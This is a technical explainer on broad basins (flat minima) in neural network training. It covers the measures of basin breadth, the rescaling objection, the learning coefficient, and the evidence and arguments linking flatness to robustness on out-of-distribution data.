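# Broad basins in neural network training and robustness to out-of-distribution inputs

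## What are a basin, its breadth and an out-of-distribution input?

A broad basin, or flat minimum, is a region where a neural network's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, can change a fair amount before the network gets noticeably worse at the task it trained on. Since the 1990s, researchers have argued that networks in such regions make fewer mistakes on new data. A later, stronger claim is that they also make fewer mistakes on data of a different kind from the training data, such as sketches when the network trained on photographs. Several training methods are based on this stronger claim.

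The evidence for the stronger claim is mixed. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image with a method designed to find flat minima. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) found several collections of models in which the flattest tended to make the most errors on unfamiliar data. Both results can be true, because a method designed to find flat minima may help for some reason other than flatness.

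### Weights, training loss and curvature

A neural network computes an output, such as a label for a picture, from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss measures how wrong the outputs are, averaged over the training examples. For a classifier, the loss on each example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it falls towards zero as that probability rises towards one.

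Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and each step subtracts a small multiple of it:

new weights = old weights − α × gradient

The multiplier α is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over the whole training set is slow, so in practice each step uses a random batch of examples, whose gradient is a noisy estimate of the full gradient. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

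In the loss landscape, each possible setting of the weights is a location, with one dimension per weight, and the loss at that setting is the height. A minimum is a point from which no small move lowers the loss.

A loss with a single weight w illustrates breadth. The loss L = ½λw² has its minimum at w = 0, and its second derivative, or curvature, is λ. If a loss of up to 0.01 is acceptable, w can lie anywhere within √(0.02/λ) of zero. This distance is about 0.14 for λ = 1 and 0.014 for λ = 100, so making the curvature 100 times larger makes the basin ten times narrower.

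With many weights, the Hessian takes the place of λ. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. Near a minimum, moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt². The one-weight picture therefore holds separately along each eigenvector, and a minimum can be steep along some and almost level along others. The full matrix is rarely practical to compute. One image classifier trained in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) has 269,722 weights, which is small by current standards, and its Hessian would have about 73 billion entries.

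### What "broad basin of attraction" can mean

The phrase "broad basin" can refer to a large set of starting points that lead to a minimum, a large low-loss region around the minimum, or low curvature at its bottom. A minimum can be broad in one of these senses without being broad in the others.

The term "basin of attraction" comes from the study of dynamical systems. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (Wu, Zhu and E, 2017) applies it to training, where a minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which gradient descent ends at that minimum. The basin's size determines how likely a random start is to lead there, but not how far the weights can move afterwards without raising the loss much. In the one-weight example, gradient descent with small enough steps reaches w = 0 from anywhere on the line, so the basin of attraction is the whole line for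 both λ = 1 and λ = 100, although one low-loss region is ten times as wide as the other.

Most people who hear "broad basin" picture the low-loss region. Huang and colleagues define the basin as the points near the minimum with a loss below 0.1, and they say they chose this definition because it makes the volume easy to compute. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, use the same cutoff for most of their tasks and 0.01 for an arithmetic task on which typical losses are much smaller. In high dimensions, volume exaggerates differences in width. If one basin is 10% wider than another in every direction, and the network has 269,722 weights, the wider basin has about 10^11,164 times the volume.

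Curvature describes the loss only near the minimum. It determines the width of a perfectly quadratic valley, as in the example above, but real valleys need not be quadratic. The loss L = w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum, so it is infinitely flat by that measure. But with a tolerance of 0.01, w can move only about 0.32, roughly twice as far as in the λ = 1 valley.

Experiments on flatness nearly always measure the low-loss region or the curvature, or something close to one of them. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, describe sharp minima as those with many large Hessian eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues require too much computation, they instead measure how high the loss can climb inside a small box around the trained weights. The starting-point sense of "basin" appears more in explanations than in measurements. Wu and colleagues define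 the basin of attraction strictly but propose to quantify its volume from the Hessian, which describes only the bottom of the basin. Huang and colleagues write of landing in an "attraction basin", but the volume they compute is that of the low-loss region. This substitution may often be harmless, but it isn't guaranteed to be. In a landscape with two valleys, the ridge between them can shift and change both basins of attraction while both valley floors stay the same.

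A few experiments bear on attraction itself. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made tiny changes to the weights early in training and found that otherwise identical runs reliably drifted apart, towards distinct minima. The effect faded quickly as training went on. This suggests that early in training a network can be extremely close to the boundary between two basins of attraction, however broad the valley it finally settles in. *Exploring the Geometry and Topology of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) reports experiments in which a trained network's weights were made to jump away from a minimum and the network was then retrained. The weights went straight back if the minimum had good test accuracy, but if it had poor test accuracy they often moved outwards first and changed direction on the way.

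In what follows, "broad basin" means a large low-loss region, and "basin of attraction" keeps its strict meaning.

### Inputs from a different source

Statisticians treat a source of data as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. An input is in-distribution if it is a new draw from the distribution that supplied the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. An ordinary test set is in-distribution because researchers collect one set of labelled examples, such as pictures, then train on most of them and test on the rest. "Generalization" on its own usually means performance on such a test set.

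Distributions can differ in several ways, and the type of difference affects what any training method can achieve. In the mildest case, noise, blur or fog lowers the image quality but the content stays the same. A new domain is a bigger change, as when a network that learned to recognise horses from photographs has to recognise a drawing of one. Training data can also contain misleading cues. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. Cha and colleagues list backgrounds, texture and geography among the misleading cues that researchers have found image classifiers using.

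In all of these cases, the correct label for a picture of a cow is still "cow". But the relation between input and label can also change, so that the same input has a different correct answer. For example, a set of economic figures that preceded rising share prices in one decade may precede falling ones in the next. A network that gives the right answer for the old data will then give the wrong answer for the same input in the new data, however flat its basin is. Cha and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming one labelling rule for all domains.

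Most of the work on new domains uses DomainBed, an evaluation protocol for domain generalization, which means training on several known domains and testing on one that the network has never seen. The baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimizes average loss on the training data. Cha and colleagues recount that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found with DomainBed that ERM matched or beat a decade of specialised methods. Cha and colleagues also give the ERM accuracies below for the five datasets, in per cent on the unseen domain.

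| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes | 85.5 |
| VLCS | Photographs from four separate collections, five classes | 77.5 |
| OfficeHome | Everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs | 66.5 |
| TerraIncognita | Wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at different sites | 46.1 |
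| DomainNet | Objects in six styles, from photographs to quick line drawings | 40.9 |

PACS and VLCS are small, with roughly 10,000 and 11,000 images. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for training image classifiers, has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and several shifted test sets are based on it. ImageNet-C applies artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet pictures. ImageNet-R contains renditions of ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons and toys, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that its makers selected because an existing classifier got them wrong, so its images are difficult for several different reasons.

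The main language test here is HANS, which tests natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In the usual training set, MNLI, shared words are a good clue that it does. HANS contains pairs for which this clue fails. For example, "the judge thanked the lawyer" does not follow from "the lawyer thanked the judge", though both sentences contain the same words. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who trained the language model BERT on MNLI 100 times and varied only the random seed. The 100 models scored almost the same on ordinary MNLI test examples, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. In-distribution accuracy could not have distinguished these models, and researchers hoped that some property of the minimum, such as its breadth, would do so in cases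 like this.

Researchers measure the breadth of a basin by moving the weights while holding the training examples fixed, and measure OOD performance by changing the examples while holding the weights fixed. Keskar and colleagues distinguish the two as "robustness to the solution" and "robustness to the data", and regard them as interdependent. They are different quantities even in a network with one weight, f(x) = wx. Moving the weight by d changes the output by dx, which depends on the size of the input, while moving the input by e changes the output by we, which depends on the size of the weight. Anyone who argues that flat minima improve OOD accuracy therefore has to explain how the two kinds of robustness are connected.

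### Early work on flat minima

The idea originally concerned in-distribution error. In the mid-1990s, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights whose training error is within a chosen tolerance. To make this computable, they fitted a box around the current weights, with each side as long as the tolerance allowed, and trained the network to enlarge the box while lowering the error. They reasoned that weights in a large box need fewer digits to specify and that, by the minimum description length principle, a network with a shorter description should generalize better.

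In one experiment they trained on 200 noisy points and tested on 120,000 more from the same generator. The noise made an error rate below 9.27% impossible. Ten conventionally trained networks exceeded this minimum by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and ten networks trained by the new method exceeded it by at most 0.25. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), a fuller account, adds the requirement that all weights in the region compute nearly the same function. It also includes a test that is arguably out-of-distribution, though the paper doesn't call it that. The networks learned to predict the direction of the German stock index from 24 sets of economic figures from 1966 to 1972, and the test covered 1973 to 1990. The flat-minimum method also beat the competing methods on this test, though results from only 24 training examples are weak evidence.

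Keskar and colleagues revived the subject in 2016 because networks trained with large batches, which make it easier to spread training over many processors, did worse on test data. They compared batches of 256 examples with batches of a tenth of the training set on six image and speech networks. Training accuracy was similar in nearly every case, but test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six, by 0.2 to 5.3 percentage points. The large-batch minima were also one to two orders of magnitude sharper by the paper's box measure. Around these minima, the loss rose sharply in only about 5% of directions and stayed fairly level in the rest.

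They proposed that noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of the basins of attraction of sharp minima, so training settles only in basins wide enough for the weights to stay despite the noise. To test this, they trained with small batches for a while and then switched to large ones. When they switched after only a few epochs (passes through the training data), training still reached a sharp minimum and accuracy was poor. When they switched after enough epochs, training reached a flat minimum and accuracy was good. The result shows that the starting point of large-batch training affects which kind of minimum it reaches. It is consistent with the proposed mechanism but doesn't prove that sharpness caused the errors.

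Later work weakened the link to batch size. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports experiments in which researchers traced the accuracy gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training and closed it by adjusting that number. It also reports ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy, given a suitable learning-rate schedule. Neither result shows whether the networks became flatter. Keskar and colleagues had already found a case in which accuracy recovered but flatness did not. They trained their deeper network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the images. It reached 90.3% accuracy with large batches and 89.8% with small ones. The large-batch network's sharpness was still 469 on their scale, compared with about 9 for the same network trained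 with small batches on the unaltered images.

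## How is the breadth of a basin measured?

Besides Keskar and colleagues' box measure, researchers quantify breadth by curvature, the effect of random noise, or the volume of the low-loss region. These measures can rank the same two minima differently. A worse problem is that most of them can give very different values for two sets of weights that compute the same function.

### Curvature, sharpness and volume

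The simplest measures reduce the eigenvalues of the Hessian to one number. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so it reflects the average curvature over all directions.

To measure sharpness, researchers change the weights by a set amount and record how much the loss rises. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise anywhere within a distance ρ of the weights w:

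worst-case sharpness = maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise when every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ:

average-case sharpness = mean over random δ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

Close to a minimum, the largest and the average rise in loss both depend only on curvature. Moving a distance t along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λt², and the rises along separate eigenvectors add up. For a total distance ρ, the loss rises most along the steepest eigenvector, by ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue. Random noise with a mean square of σ² in every direction raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.

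The radii ρ and σ are not directly comparable, because ρ limits the total distance the weights move and σ applies to each weight separately. In the image classifier mentioned earlier, which has 269,722 weights, noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves the weights a total distance of about 5.2.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that away from a minimum, where the loss has a slope, worst-case sharpness with a small radius mostly measures that slope. Average-case sharpness doesn't have this problem, because noise is as likely to move the weights downhill as uphill, so the slope's effect averages out. The difference matters for large networks, because people often stop training them well before the training error reaches zero.

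Breadth can also be measured by volume. In a quadratic valley, the weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum form an ellipsoid. Its half-width along eigenvector i is (2ε/λᵢ)^½, and its volume is the product of the half-widths times a constant that depends only on the number of weights. Small eigenvalues can therefore dominate the volume, even though they barely affect the sum of the eigenvalues. The table compares three made-up minima with two weights each.

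| Eigenvalues | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Low-loss area at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10 | 20 | 0.006 |
| 12 and 1 | 12 | 13 | 0.018 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 | 0.063 |

Of three minima with Hessian eigenvalues of 10 and 10, 12 and 1, and 100 and 0.01, the first is the flattest by the largest eigenvalue, the second is the flattest by the trace, and the third has the largest area. The large-batch minima that Keskar and colleagues found were somewhat like the third, because they were steep in only a few directions.

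### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues argued that most notions of flatness cannot explain generalization as they stand, because their values can change even when the network's behavior doesn't. Their main argument concerns the ReLU, a common operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Therefore, multiplying the weights leading into a ReLU by 10 and dividing the weights leading out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged, a change researchers call a reparametrization.

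The effect appears even in a network with two weights, f(x) = a·ReLU(bx). Suppose b is positive and the only training point is x = 1 with correct output y = 1, so the loss is L = ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 fits the point perfectly. At any such pair, the second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 1. The Hessian therefore has determinant a²b² − 1 = 0 and trace a² + b², so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b².

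The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the function that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so they make the same errors on every test set, in-distribution or not. But the nonzero eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

Worst-case sharpness differs about as much. Within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1), the loss reaches about 0.011. Within the same distance from (10, 0.1), b can fall to zero, so that the network outputs 0 for every input and the loss reaches 0.50. Dinh and colleagues use the same step for larger networks, shrinking one layer until it lies within ρ of zero and enlarging the next layer to compensate. The neighbourhood of the weights then always includes a network with a constant output.

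Volume has the opposite fault. In the example, the low-loss region is a strip around the curve ab = 1. Its width shrinks only in proportion to 1/a as a grows, so its total area is infinite. Both pairs of weights lie in this strip. Dinh and colleagues prove that in any network with one hidden ReLU layer, the connected low-loss region around a minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. All those minima are therefore equally flat by this measure.

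Counting the steep directions instead of measuring the steepest one also fails, because in deeper networks rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. The problem extends beyond ReLUs. If we describe the same networks with new parameters η, where the old weights are some function g(η), the Hessian at a minimum is multiplied on each side by g's derivative. A suitable g can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. Some standard methods already reparameterize the weights this way. Weight normalization, for instance, stores a group of weights as a length and a vector that supplies only the direction, so multiplying that vector by a constant changes the sharpness but not the function. For ordinary ReLU networks, Dinh and colleagues found no counterexample to one of Keskar and colleagues' measures, the highest loss within a random low-dimensional slice of weight space.

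The objection rules out the idea that raw sharpness alone determines how well a network generalizes. It also means that a correlation between raw sharpness and accuracy could partly reflect differences in the scale of the weights. But it concerns only which minima exist, and doesn't show that training ever reaches a point like (10, 0.1). Dinh and colleagues accept that, in earlier experiments, the minima that generalized well tended to be flatter.

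### Measures that rescaling does not change

The usual repair is to make the size of each perturbation proportional to the weight it changes. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness in this way:

adaptive sharpness = maximum over ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

Here δ/|w| is the list of relative changes, each δᵢ divided by the size of its weight. In the two-weight network, let a become a(1 + s) and b become b(1 + t). The output at x = 1 is ab(1 + s)(1 + t), which equals (1 + s)(1 + t) because ab = 1. This doesn't depend on a or b, so the largest possible loss is the same at both pairs of weights.

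The Hessian gives the same answer. Multiplying each second derivative by the sizes of the two weights it is taken with respect to makes all four entries 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The resulting matrix has eigenvalues 0 and 2, so the adaptive curvature is 2 at both points.

Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness is invariant to any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. In their experiments, it also followed in-distribution generalization more closely than ordinary sharpness did. In practice they add a small constant to each |wᵢ| for numerical stability, which makes the invariance approximate. With a constant of 0.01, the curvature in the example is 2.04 at (1, 1) and 2.21 at (10, 0.1). Keskar and colleagues' box was an early version of the same idea, but its constant was 1, which is much larger than a typical weight, so the box corrected only partly for scale.

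Real networks allow more kinds of rescaling than the example does. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined those in ResNets (convolutional image networks with shortcut connections) and vision transformers. Many come from normalization layers, which reset the scale of the numbers passing through them and so cancel any multiplier on the weights just before them. Others multiply one matrix by a constant and divide another by it. Scaling perturbations by |w| removes the effect of all of these rescalings. One of them is only approximate, because transformers often use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that doesn't follow the multiplication rule exactly.

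Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, correct for scale in one layer at a time. They write the network as f(x) = g(wφ(x)), where φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute, w is the weight matrix of the chosen layer, and g is everything after it. Their measure, relative flatness, is

κ = sum over all pairs of rows s, s′ of ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ × trace(Hₛ,ₛ′)

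where wₛ is a row of w, ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ is the dot product of two rows, and Hₛ,ₛ′ holds the second derivatives of the loss for those rows. Despite the name, a larger value means a sharper minimum. In the two-weight network, choosing a as the layer gives a² × b² = 1, and choosing b gives b² × a² = 1, so the value is 1 at both pairs of weights.

The formula follows from the identity w(φ + Aφ) = (w + wA)φ. Changing the features by Aφ has the same effect on the output as changing the weights by wA, and Petzka and colleagues build robustness guarantees on this equivalence. In linear regression with squared loss, the Hessian is the same for every w, so ordinary curvature cannot distinguish one solution from another. Relative flatness can, because it reduces to a constant times ‖w‖², the penalty on large weights in ridge regression. Relative flatness is also unaffected by rescaling whole layers or individual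 neurons, except the neurons that produce the features φ. Standardizing the outputs of those neurons in a preprocessing step removes this exception.

Liang and colleagues (2019) introduced another measure, the Fisher-Rao norm. It is the square root of wᵀFw, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If the squared loss in the two-weight example corresponds to Gaussian noise of variance 1, F equals the Hessian at the minimum and the norm is 2ab, which is 2 at both pairs of weights. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, estimate the norm from the weights and the gradients of the loss, without second derivatives. Petzka and colleagues object that the norm lacks a strong theoretical connection to generalization.

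### What the corrections leave unfixed

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of a classifier's outputs. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. Multiplying all the logits by 5 makes the predicted probabilities more extreme but doesn't change the predicted labels or the accuracy. This is not a reparametrization, because the outputs change. If the network already classifies its training examples correctly, scaling up the logits moves the loss towards zero and reduces the sharpness.

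Two classifiers that predict the same label for every input can differ widely in adaptive curvature. One example is a two-class classifier with one weight w, an input of 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(−w)). Its adaptive curvature, w² times the second derivative of the loss, is about 0.42 at w = 2 and 0.0045 at w = 10, so the classifier with w = 10 is about 90 times flatter by this measure. To remove the effect of overall scale, Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt a proposal from Tsuzuku and colleagues and divide each input's logits by their standard deviation across the classes. They report sharpness both with and without this step.

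Invariance also doesn't determine which measure to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input xᵢ by uᵢvᵢ and add up the results. This is the two-weight example repeated for every input, without the ReLU, and the network's output depends on the weights only through the products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. They calculate its adaptive sharpness at a perfect fit, for suitably standardized inputs and small perturbations. With one choice of perturbation sizes, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case sharpness is proportional to the largest |βᵢ|. Making the perturbations proportional to |w| replaces |βᵢ| with βᵢ² in both results.

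Suppose the products βᵢ are (2, 0, 0, 0) in one network and (1, 1, 1, 1) in another. The sum of the |βᵢ| is 2 for the first and 4 for the second, so the first is flatter by this measure. The largest |βᵢ| is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second is flatter by that measure. The sum of squares is 4 for both. Rescaling changes none of these numbers. Which measure is useful depends on the task, for instance on whether the correct answer uses only a few of the inputs.

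Adaptive sharpness also corrects only for multiplying and dividing weights. It offers no protection against the general rewritings that Dinh and colleagues described.

### Zero curvature and the learning coefficient

The two-weight network always has one zero eigenvalue, and for λ = 0 the half-width (2ε/λ)^½ is infinite. This fits the level curve ab = 1, along which the loss never rises. But a valley of limited width can also have a zero eigenvalue, as the loss w⁴ showed earlier. A comment on the blog post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* considers the family L = w^(2k). The loss stays below ε when |w| < ε^(1/(2k)), so the low-loss region has width 2ε^(1/(2k)).

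| Loss | Second derivative at w = 0 | Width at ε = 0.0001 | Width at ε = 0.00000001 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² (k = 1) | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ (k = 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ (k = 3) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.093 | 1/6 |

The Hessian at the minimum is zero for both w⁴ and w⁶, though the w⁶ valley is more than twice as wide at ε = 0.0001. The two can be distinguished by how quickly they narrow as the tolerance ε falls. Making ε 10,000 times smaller divides the width by 100 for w², by 10 for w⁴ and by about 4.6 for w⁶.

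The learning coefficient measures this rate. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different weights can give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to individual minima. They consider a small neighbourhood of a minimum and the volume V(ε) of the weights in it whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

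V(ε) ≈ c · ε^r · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where r is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. (Papers on the subject write λ for the learning coefficient, but λ already stands for eigenvalues here.) When m = 1, the volume is simply proportional to ε^r. A lower r means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the basin is broader at small tolerances. In terms of description length, r is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerated error halves.

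If no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, r is half the number of weights, whatever the curvature. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, note that the determinant of the Hessian affects only the constant c in this case, and that the determinant formula fails once an eigenvalue is zero. With two weights, w₁² + w₂² has r = 1, and w₁²w₂⁴, which is constant along both axes, has r = 1/4. The network a·ReLU(bx) has r = 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), because the loss is quadratic across the valley and constant along it. Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of variables do not alter r. This result covers rescaling and many of the general rewritings. Restricting the volume to a small neighbourhood also avoids the infinite volumes.

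But the coefficient measures how fast a basin shrinks, and a basin with a low coefficient can still be small. The loss 1,000,000·w⁴ has a learning coefficient of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for w². At ε = 0.0001, its low-loss region is only 0.006 wide, compared with 0.02 for w², and it is wider only when ε is below 0.000001. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore estimates the volume itself at a chosen tolerance, to compare networks from unrelated parts of weight space. The method can also define the region by how much the network's predictions change instead of by the loss, which makes the volume meaningful for networks that are not at a minimum.

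### Estimating the coefficient in real networks

An exact calculation requires a technique from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, which is intractable for most networks. Lau and colleagues instead let the weights wander near the minimum and record the loss. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights w* and repeats a simple step. The step moves the weights a little down the gradient on a random batch, pulls them slightly back towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise. The estimate is

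estimated learning coefficient = (n / log n) × (mean loss during the walk − loss at w*)

where n is the number of training examples. In a broad basin the noise can carry the weights a long way without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. This makes it a relative of average-case sharpness, except that the loss itself shapes the noise.

The one-weight losses show why this formula gives the exponent. If the pull towards w* is weak, the walk visits each weight with probability proportional to exp(−tL), where t = n / log n. For L = w^(2k), the mean of tL under that distribution is exactly 1/(2k), the learning coefficient. In real networks t is large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so t is about 4,600, and a mean rise of 0.01 in the loss gives an estimate of about 46.

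The main evidence that this works comes from deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in sequence. They can compute only linear functions, but their loss landscapes have many level directions, and Aoyagi published exact learning coefficients for them in 2024. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, found that the estimates matched the exact values in networks of up to 100 million weights. They also found that, on small ReLU networks, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower method that uses the full training set at every step. The comparison with Aoyagi's values is imperfect because each is the lowest coefficient among all the best minima, whereas each estimate describes one randomly chosen minimum. Furman and Lau expect the two to be close but are not certain.

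No theorem guarantees such good results. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume limits on how fast the gradient grows with distance. Deep linear networks with two or more layers break those limits, and an earlier theorem shows that a full-gradient version of SGLD diverges when growth is that fast. They tested five samplers against known coefficients and got the best results from SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each weight's step using its recent gradients. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) also reports that this version beat plain SGLD on deep linear networks. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies a similar preconditioned sampler to transformer language models.

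Nobody knows the true coefficient for transformers or ordinary image networks, so the estimates cannot be checked directly. They also depend on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varied only these settings on one trained model and found that the estimate changed log-linearly with the strength of the pull towards w* at several step sizes. A step size that is too small can leave the weights almost where they started and give an estimate near zero. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values only between models that share a context, such as networks that differ in one training setting.

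Measurements during training are even harder, because the weights are not yet at a minimum and the walk can reach a lower loss than it started from. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that the usual formula gives a negative number on a slope with no curvature, though a true learning coefficient can't be negative. An alternative from Imai multiplies the variance of the loss during the walk by t² and needs no starting loss. On the same slope it gives a positive number that depends on how far the weights can move, so it doesn't isolate the learning coefficient there either.

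Random batches add a further error to the variance, because the measured loss varies from batch to batch even when the weights don't change. Cai measured the loss on several batches at each point of the walk to estimate this noise, then subtracted it. In small networks training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5% of the raw variance after 40 epochs. Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw variance fell in all five training runs, but the corrected values reached a low point in mid-training and then rose.

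### What the measures cost

Repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by suitable vectors gives good estimates of its largest eigenvalue and its trace without writing out the full matrix. Each multiplication takes about as much compute as a few gradient computations. The table lists the main computational requirements and how each measure responds to moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the two-weight example.

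| Measure | Change from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 2 to 100.01 | Repeated Hessian–vector products |
| Hessian trace | 2 to 100.01 | Hessian–vector products with random vectors |
| Worst-case sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 to 0.50 | A search for the worst perturbation, with a gradient at each step |
| Average-case sharpness, small σ | About 50 times larger | Loss evaluations only, at many random perturbations |
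| Worst-case adaptive sharpness, ρ = 0.1 | None (0.011) | As for worst-case sharpness |
| Relative flatness | None (1) | Second derivatives for every pair of rows in one layer |
| Fisher-Rao norm | None (2) | Gradients on the training data |
| Learning coefficient | None (1/2) | Hundreds or thousands of sampling steps, each about as costly as a training step |

Relative flatness takes a lot of computation when the layer has many rows, because it is calculated over pairs of rows. A final layer for 10 classes has 100 pairs, and one for 1,000 classes has a million. The direct volume estimate in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* requires far fewer samples than estimating the learning coefficient does.

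In the largest set of out-of-distribution comparisons, Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly use worst-case adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change by at most a fixed fraction of its own size (0.2% for their ImageNet models and 0.05% for BERT). They average the sharpness over batches of 256 training examples. To find the worst perturbation, they use Auto-PGD, a method designed to find inputs that fool a classifier, and about 20 steps are usually enough. On CIFAR-10 they compare 12 definitions of sharpness, including ordinary and average-case ones.

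Mason-Williams and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao norm, relative flatness at the final layer, and an average-case sharpness based on 100 perturbed copies of the weights. They left out information geometric sharpness, another invariant measure, because computing it was infeasible for networks of the size they studied. Lau and colleagues use the learning coefficient to compare image networks that differ in learning rate, batch size or momentum.

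## Why would a broad basin protect a model when its inputs change?

Two main arguments suggest that broad basins help with unfamiliar inputs. The first is that new data shift the loss surface sideways, and a model in a broad basin still has a low loss after the shift. The second is that changing an input has the same effect on the output as changing the weights, so a network that tolerates changes to its weights should also tolerate changes to its inputs. Both arguments hold exactly in some simple cases, but neither the arguments nor the theorems that formalize the link cover inputs with features that were absent from the training data.

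### A shifted loss surface

The loss surface depends on the data as well as on the network. If we compute the loss on sketches instead of photographs, every setting of the weights gets a new height, and the lowest point usually moves. Suppose the new surface has the same shape as the old one and has only moved sideways by Δ, a vector with one entry per weight. The trained weights were at the bottom of the old valley, so they now lie Δ away from the bottom of the new one. This raises the loss by about

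extra loss ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian at the minimum. With one weight, this is ½λΔ². A shift of 0.1 then adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature λ is 1, and 0.5 if it is 100.

Izmailov and colleagues made this argument about ordinary test sets, whose loss surface differs slightly from the training set's. Cha and colleagues conjecture that flatness matters more for new domains, because the two surfaces differ more. *Exploring Flat Minima for Domain Generalization with Large Learning Rates* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) states the idea as a theorem, adapted from earlier work on corrupted weights. Near the two minima, the loss of any weights on the new domain is approximately the loss of shifted weights on the training domain, plus a constant. The shift is the difference between the best weights for each domain, and the constant is the difference between the lowest losses. If sketches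 are inherently harder to classify than photographs, the constant is large, and flatness does not reduce it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the theorem on PACS, with art paintings as the unseen domain. They plotted the losses along the line between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the paintings. The shifted training loss stayed close to the real test loss. This shows the approximation can hold, but the evidence is one plot along one direction, which they needed the test data to find.

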